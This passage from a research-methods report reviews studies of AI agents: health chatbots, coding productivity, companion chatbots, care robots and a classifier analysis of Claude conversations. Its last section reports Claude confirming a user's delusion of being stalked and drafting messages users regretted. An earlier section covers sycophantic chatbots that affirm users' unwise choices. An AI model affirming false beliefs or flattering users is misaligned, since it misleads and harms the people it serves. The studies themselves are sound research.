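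Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, built and tested an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation and drawing up a list of questions. In the Google Health app, 802 US adults talked either to this agent or to a control chatbot that ran on the same language model with minimal instructions. The agent got higher ratings from both clinicians and patients. Because both used the same model, the difference must come from the way the agent structured the conversation. But everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better than writing a list on paper.

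It is getting harder to keep a control group away from AI. Bean and colleagues note that few search engines were showing AI-written summaries when they collected their data. Someone who searches for a symptom today may well read one. Participants in online studies may also use a chatbot without mentioning it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a very high rate of this among people recruited through the platform MTurk. It also reports that on Prolific, which Bean and colleagues used, asking people not to use AI reduced detected use to zero. The paper had no certain way of telling which answers a model had written, so it may have missed some use.

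If control participants secretly use the same kind of agent as the treatment group, the two groups become more alike, and any real benefit or harm looks smaller than it is. Recording participants' screens would help, and so would asking them about it afterwards, as Bean and colleagues did.

### Blinding and who takes part

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which version they have, so that their expectations don't affect the result. The Oxford participants could not tell which of the three models they were using. The control group knew it had no chatbot, and full blinding is rarely possible when a study compares using an agent with not using one.

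Researchers can still hide the purpose of a study, which helps because people who know what a researcher hopes to find sometimes try to produce it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about chatbots' health advice, was presented to participants as a survey of general attitudes to AI and health information. The experiment also used standardised conversations, so that differences in the chatbot's replies could not explain differences between groups. This gives tighter control than the Oxford design, but because participants don't write their own messages, researchers can't observe what happens when someone leaves out a symptom.

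Online recruitment is quick, and the Oxford team used it to match each group to the UK population on basic demographics. This matching does not make the participants typical in other ways, since everyone on such a platform is used to reading instructions and filling in forms on a screen. The Chinese trial was more selective, admitting only people with a record of high-quality answers in earlier surveys and excluding anyone who finished implausibly fast.

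The speed rule could also bias the comparison, because it excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group but under six in the DeepSeek group. If quick workers tend to be less careful, the rule would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better. Random assignment protects a comparison only if the researchers don't then remove different kinds of people from each group. In the Oxford trial, 101 people dropped out after assignment, but each group lost a similar number (between 20 and 30).

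### Feeling faster and being faster

Experiments with an objective measure can also test whether users accurately judge how much an agent helps them. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Randomising tasks instead of people let them compare each programmer's work with and without AI tools.

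The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code extremely well, so it is weak evidence about current coding agents. The participants' misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to persist. They were experts being timed on their own work, and they still thought the tools made them faster when the tools slowed them down. A company that surveys its staff about how much time an agent saves them could be just as wrong, in either direction.

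METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data a poor guide to the size of the effect.

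The main difficulty was the condition without AI. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, and METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

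An experiment that compares people working with and without an agent works best while the agent is still optional, because once people depend on it, the volunteers willing to give it up become less and less typical. Comparing two versions of the agent would avoid this recruitment problem, but it would not show what the agent adds.

### Users' ratings and experts' ratings

Many studies only ask people what they thought of the agent, without measuring accuracy or speed. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found that the evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms came mainly from people's own reports of their views and use. Much of it concerned whether people intended to follow the advice rather than whether they followed it.

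*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for planning such studies, based on a review of 39 systems that combine people and AI. Following the international usability standard, it separates effectiveness (whether users achieve their goal), efficiency (how much time and effort they need) and satisfaction (how they feel about it). The Oxford trial mostly measured effectiveness, and METR measured efficiency. Ratings of how pleasant or trustworthy a chatbot seems measure satisfaction, and can't replace measures of effectiveness or efficiency.

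In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better at choosing a level of care and worse at naming conditions. Nobody had told them the right answers, so they couldn't know how well they had done. Real patients often have to decide whether to trust a chatbot without knowing the right answers either.

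People without medical training also have trouble seeing differences in quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions a patient might ask. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more complete and accurate. With ten laypeople, averaging about 25 years old, the study is weak evidence about patients in general.

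Tan and colleagues had a far larger sample and found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and participants' own. They conclude that the two capture complementary aspects of the agent, which is reasonable, since a patient knows better than a doctor whether a conversation addressed their worries. But the result also means that developers can't substitute one rating for the other. Neither rating measures whether the appointment itself went better, which Tan and colleagues leave to future studies.

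### Wizard-of-Oz studies

Researchers often want to know how people would respond to a robot or animated character that doesn't work yet. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls some or all of the agent's actions while the participant believes it is acting by itself. The name refers to the man behind the curtain in the novel. The computer scientist J. F. Kelley popularised the name in the 1980s with a study of a computer that appeared to understand English.

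Suppose a team wants to know whether a care robot should wait or offer a prompt when an older person stops mid-sentence. An operator in the next room watches through the robot's camera, chooses its replies from a prepared list and presses a button to turn its head. The operator waits ten seconds after a pause for half the participants and two seconds for the other half. The team can find out which version people prefer before anyone has written software that detects pauses reliably. Afterwards, the team tells the participants about the operator, because the method involves deceiving them.

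The operator is both the method's strength and its main weakness. A person can follow a mumbled sentence and will usually know whether someone has finished speaking, so the study shows how people respond to an agent that hardly ever misunderstands them, whereas the finished robot will do so more often. Operators also get tired, and if they know what the team hopes to find, they may unintentionally perform the favoured version more carefully. Laurel Riek, who reviewed 54 such studies in human-robot interaction in 2012, proposed that researchers report what the operator controlled, how they were trained and what mistakes they made.

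The BOCCO emo trial also relied on human operators, but its participants knew about them. In a true Wizard-of-Oz study, participants would have attributed the operators' sympathy to the machine.

### Standard questionnaires

Research teams used to write their own questions about how friendly or lifelike an agent seemed, which made studies hard to compare. In 2009 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaire for robots. Respondents rate a robot on five-point scales between opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". The answers give scores for anthropomorphism (how human the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety.

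The last of these is easy to misread because its questions are about the respondent's own state, such as whether they feel anxious or relaxed. The physical robot in the HODAgent tests kept moving for a moment after someone told it to stop, but a robot like that could still get a good score from people who had never needed to stop it. Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman also found that several of the scales were so strongly correlated that they might mostly reflect a general good or bad impression, and developed their own scales for humanness, eeriness and attractiveness.

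The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, which Siska Fitrianie and colleagues published in 2022, is broader. It applies to chatbots and animated characters as well as robots, and its topics include the agent's appearance and likeability, trust, attentiveness, coherence and whether the user and the agent seem to be working together. The long version has 90 questions and the short version has 24. Using a shared questionnaire lets a team compare its agent with earlier ones, and tested questions are more likely to give stable results than new, untested ones.

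All these instruments record impressions, which most developers of a companion or counsellor need to know about because people won't keep using an agent they find creepy. But even perfectly consistent ratings of perceived intelligence and trust do not show how intelligent the agent is or whether it deserves to be trusted.

### Listening and mimicry in virtual reality

Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires of this kind in *Listening and Mirroring* to find out what makes an animated counsellor seem empathic. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset, see the counsellor across a table and talk with it aloud. GPT-4o mini writes the counsellor's replies, with no hidden human operator. Gomez and colleagues call the counsellor embodied because it has a visible body, but in this report's terms it is a virtual agent.

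The experiment varied two features of the counsellor's behaviour. Its replies either showed that it was listening, by acknowledging feelings and referring to details of what the person had just said, or were neutral and professional. It also either copied the person's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching after a few seconds or did not. Each of the 20 participants had four short conversations, one for each combination, and rated the counsellor after each. The order varied between participants so that practice or boredom would not favour one version.

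These are the average empathy scores, from a scale on which participants rated 12 traits such as "warm" and "supportive":

| Counsellor's replies | Without mimicry | With mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Showing that it listened | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Listening raised the empathy score by about seven points on average, or roughly half a standard deviation (p = 0.013). Mimicry raised it by about three points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Mimicry may have made the counsellor seem more human, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Neither feature had a detectable effect on how eerie the counsellor seemed.

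Even the main result is tentative, because the study had only 20 participants. Gomez and colleagues analysed four outcomes, besides checking that participants had noticed the listening. A strict correction for testing four outcomes would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the empathy result would just miss it. The researchers also did not match the two versions for length, so the replies that showed listening may have been longer. Some of the effect could come from the counsellor saying more.

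The study also reports that the more the counsellor copied women's behaviour, the more empathic and human they found it. The evidence for this is much weaker. Only eight participants were women, and the analysis treats their 16 conversations, two each, as if they came from 16 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Women who smiled more would also have been copied more, and they may already have been enjoying the conversation. Gomez and colleagues present the finding as exploratory.

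Several participants said that the counsellor interrupted them or started talking while they were pausing to think, a problem that the two features did not cover. A Wizard-of-Oz version would probably not have revealed this, because a human operator would have waited. The interruptions may be the most useful finding for someone developing such a counsellor, since a sympathetic reply does little good if it cuts the person off.

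None of the ratings show whether talking to the counsellor helped anyone. The participants were volunteers answering getting-to-know-you questions, not people seeking help, and they spent only a short time with each version. Their ratings might also have fallen once the novelty wore off.

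## Trials and home deployments lasting weeks or months

Someone can find an animated counsellor warm after ten minutes and be bored with it a month later. Other effects take time to appear at all, so researchers give people an agent for weeks or months and measure them repeatedly. Several outcomes need this kind of study:

- Dependence builds up through repeated use, and is easiest to see when someone tries to stop or loses access.
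- Loneliness reflects a person's relationships, which change slowly as they call friends more or less often.
- Learning has to last. A child may know a new word at the end of a lesson and have forgotten it a week later.
- Loss of skill sets in only after someone has left the work to the agent for a while.
- Trust after errors may collapse, recover or stay too high. If a robot reminds a woman to take pills she has already taken, a single session ends before anyone can see whether she ignores the next reminder.

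Long chatbot trials have mostly measured loneliness and dependence. Evidence on skills and on trust after errors is much scarcer.

A study of a single conversation can miss an effect that emerges over a month of conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of a language model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. After four weeks, people who used the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used the colder ones, by about six points on a 100-point scale. The study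 detected no such difference after a single session.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

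None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described early benefits of voice chatbots that faded with heavy use, and some summaries still repeat this. Both the chatbot and the participants did behave differently in conversations across conditions. A benchmark that scored only the conversations would have found differences between the chatbot versions, but these did not lead to significant differences in the outcomes, at least within four weeks.

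Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation rather than an experimental result.

Suppose a student's relationship ends in the second week of a chatbot trial. She feels lonely and talks to the chatbot for an hour every evening. The data will show heavy use and high loneliness, but the break-up caused both. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't help, because the break-up came later. Heavy use may also have made some people lonelier, but to find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, for example by asking some to use it for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

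Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether chatbot use itself had an effect. All the versions could have helped equally, harmed equally or done nothing. If average loneliness had fallen in every group, the chatbot might have been the cause, but so might regression to the mean or the end of winter.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games made a good comparison because they also involve typing words alone on a device, in an app with rewards and adverts for a subscription. Any difference between the groups would therefore be more likely to come from the companionship than from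 the daily routine, the surveys or the pay.

Among the 155 people who finished, the Replika group was neither more nor less lonely than the word-game group, and the groups did not differ significantly in social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but it could easily have missed a small one.

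Guingrich and Graziano then looked at who saw the chatbot as humanlike, attributing qualities such as consciousness or feelings to it. People who most wanted company on the first day were more likely to see it this way (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social life and relationships more (0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the chatbot affects people's relationships with each other because people see it as humanlike.

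That explanation is plausible, but the trial supports it only weakly. Whether participants saw Replika as humanlike was not randomized, so confounding is possible. Those who did also scored no differently on the social health questionnaire, which didn't ask about the chatbot, so they may have believed that Replika helped them when it hadn't. Some participants also attributed a mind to the word games, and those who did so more reported a larger effect on their social life. In the researchers' model, this link was about as strong as the one for Replika (0.31 against 0.30). Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's family life, so part of the pattern may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

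### Newer companion trials

A trial can also compare a chatbot with another person. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial, published in 2026, with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with an AI "friend" called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam left students in a less negative mood than the journal did, so measuring only mood after each chat would have made the chatbot look successful.

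This result may help explain why loneliness fell in the BOCCO emo trial, whose participants knew that people were writing the robot's replies. But students have plenty of chances to meet others, and UBC's Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a more favourable result among severely lonely Chinese students, whose loneliness fell more with Replika than without it at one, three and five months. The severity of their loneliness or the longer period could explain the difference from the null result with word games.

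The largest of the new trials, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), studied sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to affirm whatever the user thinks. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, although they spent about as much time with others. They also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

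The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. The analysis compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show that an affirming chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, where affirmation was most likely to matter. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% picked the affirming one to continue with. Those who did were more likely to mention feeling understood than getting useful advice. If affirmation does make human company less satisfying, many users would still choose an affirming chatbot.

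### Taking the chatbot away

It is getting harder to find people who don't already use AI, as METR discovered in its second trial with programmers. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

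Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Even so, people who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot as they normally would. Working time, mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

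Because people were randomly assigned to give up AI, this is better evidence about cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. It also complicates that link, since the time people normally spent with AI each day made no detectable difference to how much they benefited from stopping. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years.

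However, the participants knew what they had given up, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus while the one-day group could earn $5.71. Someone paid to go two weeks without AI might make a point of seeing friends. Giving up a tool is also not the reverse of starting to use it, because a person who has let old habits lapse may need longer than two weeks to rebuild them, or may find the change refreshing only because it is temporary.

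### Paro in care homes

Some of the best long-term evidence on care robots is older than language models. In Queensland, Australia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues enrolled 28 care homes in a randomised trial of Paro, the robotic seal. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a systematic review, describes the design. Over ten weeks, residents with dementia had either 15 minutes with Paro on three afternoons a week, the same time with a plush toy that looked like Paro, or their usual care. The toy was a control, like the word games in the Replika trial, and allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the robot's responses from that of having something soft to hold.

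Moyle and colleagues published the main results, from 415 residents, in 2017. In video recordings, residents looked at and talked to Paro more than the toy, and they showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents with usual care. But scores on a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The schedule fixed each resident's total exposure at seven and a half hours, so the trial can't show how often residents would have picked Paro up by themselves.

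The activity armband results are harder to interpret. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, daytime and night-time step counts both fell further with Paro. Less wandering at night is probably good, but less walking by day may not be. Many people's data are also missing, as the daytime figures cover only 175 residents and the night-time figures 280. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that residents with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more over the ten weeks, so the researchers recommended Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation.

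*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* randomised the amount of use, which the MIT and OpenAI trial could not do. Japanese group homes held hour-long Paro sessions either once or three times a week for a month. The trial had no group without the robot, on the grounds that many studies already supported Paro. If both groups had improved equally, it would have been impossible to tell whether one session a week was enough or Paro had no effect.

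### Language-model robots at home

Robots that use language models have a much shorter record in long-term deployments. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that much of the research on such deployments predates these robots.

*ELLA* (2026) describes a robot that uses generative AI to help young children learn language. A small number of families had it at home for eight days, and the study reports short-term gains in the words that children understood. There was no later test, so the children may since have forgotten the words. There was also no comparison group, and parents who have just received such a robot may read and talk with their child more than usual, which could also explain the gains. Eight days is long enough to find out whether families can fit the robot into their routines, but not whether they will keep using it.

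*A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study and a home pilot of Blossom, a small robot that guides anxious university students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The software can connect to language models, but the exercises follow a set curriculum. In the laboratory study, 103 people reported less stress and anxiety by the end of one session and gave the system an average usability score of 78.9 out of 100. Four people then used it at home for six weeks and gave it 87.5. Four people are too few for the higher score to mean much, so the home pilot was more useful as a test of whether the robot kept working and whether researchers could maintain it remotely.

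*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a larger study with a comparison group, in which half of 60 older people living alone had an AI care robot for two months. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. The review also covers interviews about a companion robot that uses a language model. Interviewees in London and Osaka liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and privacy.

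Researchers do not yet know how much a robot's body contributes. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled trials with older people and found signs that robots ease loneliness somewhat more than agents without a body. But this comparison is between separate studies, which also had different participants and conversations. *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025) compared the humanoid robot Pepper with a virtual agent more directly, using the same dialogues for both over eight weeks. It had only 23 participants and focused on how people perceived the agents, so a larger trial is still needed to test the effect on loneliness.

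### Novelty and software updates

A novelty effect is a reaction to a new system that fades as people get used to it. Kirk and colleagues could measure it because participants rated their chatbot after every conversation. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. A developer who chose between the versions after one session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm one.

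By contrast, attachment, measured by weekly ratings of how sad participants were that their conversations had finished, rose by about two points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of people as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this class. This is a statistical label, not a diagnosis, and some people probably received it because of ordinary variation in a few weekly ratings.

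The trial found that the warmer versions did not improve wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was zero, and the trial was large enough to give a narrow interval, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

Some features of a home robot can lose their novelty sooner than others. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families soon lost interest in the robot's jokes and dances but kept up its core activities for longer. They felt that the jokes had still helped by getting children into the routine. Total minutes of use would have shown the overall decline, but not the difference between features or the benefit families saw in the jokes.

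A software update during a trial can renew novelty effects. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) summarises research on other technologies that found these effects are strongest just after a system arrives or changes. If a company gives its companion robot a new voice in the fifth week of an eight-week trial and use goes up, the researchers can't tell whether people prefer the new voice or are just curious about it. The comparison with a control group is still fair, but the result combines two versions of the robot, and nobody has tested either for the full eight weeks.

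Researchers can prevent an agent from changing during a trial by freezing its software. Kirk and colleagues ran their own copy of a model that anyone can download. The disadvantage is that frozen software can be out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Guingrich and Graziano used the live Replika app, which is closer to real use, but the company could have changed it at any time. A home robot is harder to freeze because it may need repairs or security fixes during the trial. At a minimum, researchers can record which version each person used each day and check whether the results changed after an update.

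### Dropout and uneven use

Long studies lose participants, and the people who leave often differ from those who stay. Murayama and Takase report that one person left the BOCCO emo trial because of a hearing problem. An average that excludes this person describes the robot's effect only on people who can hear it.

Surveys that follow people for a year lose far more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with AI characters, and concluded that continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey of adults in four countries.

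| Study | Length | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 80% (500 of 625) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 85% (155 of 183) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated sessions | 4 weeks | 91% of those who had at least one session |
| PsyPost | 12 months, four surveys | 46% (979 of 2,149) |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year, two surveys | 37% (439 of 1,182) |

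Of the 439 Character.AI users who returned for the follow-up survey, 108 no longer used chatbots. How the other 743 were doing is unknown. The survey would understate the problem if the people who grew most unhappy were the least likely to answer, and overstate it if contented people had lost interest. A statistical correction models who returns, but it relies on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. The study is also observational, so it can't establish cause, a limitation it shares with the findings on heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

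Dropout harms a trial most when it differs between groups. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, perhaps because the one-day group had much less money to gain. A rough calculation suggests that the whole effect would disappear if the extra dropouts, about 12% of the one-day group, had become less lonely than the rest of their group by about 0.85 standard deviations. That is a large difference, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result. But a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations would make the result statistically non-significant. Zhao and colleagues report similar estimates after reweighting the data for dropout.

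People who stay in a trial may still not follow its instructions. Among those in the two-week group who finished, 81% fully gave up AI. Dropping the other 19% from the analysis could bias the results, because people who manage two weeks without AI may have busier social lives to begin with. Researchers therefore usually keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of asking people to stop using AI, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of actually stopping.

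Researchers can instead make use more even from the start. Guingrich and Graziano paid weekly bonuses of up to $10 and checked screenshots of each day's session, and both the Replika and word-game groups took part about 6.6 days a week. This made the groups easier to compare, but people who talk to Replika for a bonus may respond differently from people who seek it out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is reassuring about people assigned to use Replika, but it is little evidence about those who choose it because they are lonely.

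### When the agent goes away

When a successful trial of a companion ends, participants may lose something they have grown attached to. At the end of the four-week chatbot trial, Kirk and colleagues let people take extra time to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. These people had already reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). Few of them felt worse afterwards, though 16% of those with the coldest version did.

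Losing an agent can also have benefits. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from what appears to be the same eight-week trial, in which some autistic children who had used a social robot kept it and others gave it up. Those who kept it became less anxious, while those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and empathy. Parents may have played with their children more after the robot was gone, but the researchers did not record how families spent their time. A trial that measured only anxiety or only social skills would have missed this trade-off.

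Researchers therefore have to plan how a trial will end before it begins. Kirk and colleagues let participants stop a conversation and report harm at any time, debriefed them weekly, and ended by explaining the study and providing information about relationships with AI. For young children or people with dementia, an explanation may not be enough, and reducing use gradually would probably be kinder than removing the robot suddenly. Researchers also need to check on participants afterwards, because a final survey completed the day before the robot is removed will miss any distress that its removal causes.

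Letting people keep the device is another option. Four of the five women who lived with RoBoHoN for 18 months wanted to keep using it, according to *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*. But a robot left in the home may lose its ability to converse if that depends on a service that ends with the study. For BOCCO emo to keep conversing, someone would have to keep paying its operators.

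## Usage records, accident rates and incident reports from deployed agents

A trial follows hundreds of people for a few weeks. A company that runs an agent collects records for as long as people use it, so its data can include events too rare for any trial to catch. But these users were not randomly assigned the agent, the company usually holds the data, and a count of bad events means little without a measure of how much people used the agent.

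### Studying conversations at scale

A developer can't have its staff read millions of conversations, both because there are too many and because users expect privacy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models do the reading. They wanted to know how often Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, risks what they call disempowerment, in which users come to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They drew a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and processed it in four stages:

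1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained, or 7% of the sample.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk and on four circumstances that might increase it, such as the user being in a crisis.
3. The same model wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
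4. Software grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and a model summarised each group.

The last stage protects privacy because the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations, not individual conversations. A summary might describe users who ask Claude to script every message to a romantic interest, and it would include typical phrases but no verbatim quotations. But this also makes errors harder to notice. During development, Sharma and colleagues found that some summaries did not match the conversations behind them.

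### How often Claude's users were at risk

The most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was to users' grasp of reality. For example, Claude confirmed someone's belief that intelligence agencies were stalking them. In roughly one in 300 conversations, the user was in a severely vulnerable state.

These ratings describe a risk of harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the conversations that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), users had adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), they had acted in a way they seemed to regret. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

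About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the product for, and would probably be much higher for the same model in a companion app.

To check the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The classifier gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

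That is reasonable agreement, but it is not enough to establish a rate as low as 0.076%, which corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly marked 1% of the 110,000 screened conversations as severe, that alone would have produced about 1,100 cases. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The narrow confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not misclassification. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement. The large differences between topics are more believable than the exact rates.

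Sharma and colleagues' evidence on trends is weaker still. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may complain about them less often, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of rated conversations.

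Users gave risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The main exceptions were conversations in which they regretted something they had done. A developer that trained its model on these ratings could reward the behaviour it wanted to prevent.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her husband is manipulating her. Claude says yes and drafts a message telling him she is leaving. The transcript ends there, so it doesn't show whether she deletes the message, sends it and is relieved, or sends it and regrets it for years. The study would count the regret only if she expressed it in the same conversation.

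Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low. They found no cases in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but someone who had done so may never notice it, let alone report it to a chatbot. Classification errors could also make the rates too high, so they are not a reliable minimum.

The analysis also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who has ten troubling conversations in a week could count ten times, and a slow change over months would not show up in any single conversation. The records also don't show what the woman would have done if she had asked a friend instead. The MIT and OpenAI trial had questionnaires from the people whose chats it analysed, but ordinary usage records don't include these.

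Two of the four researchers did the study while at Anthropic, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations. The team has published its classifier instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot's conversations. Until one does, there is no good reason to assume other chatbots' rates would resemble Claude's.

### Driverless taxis against human drivers

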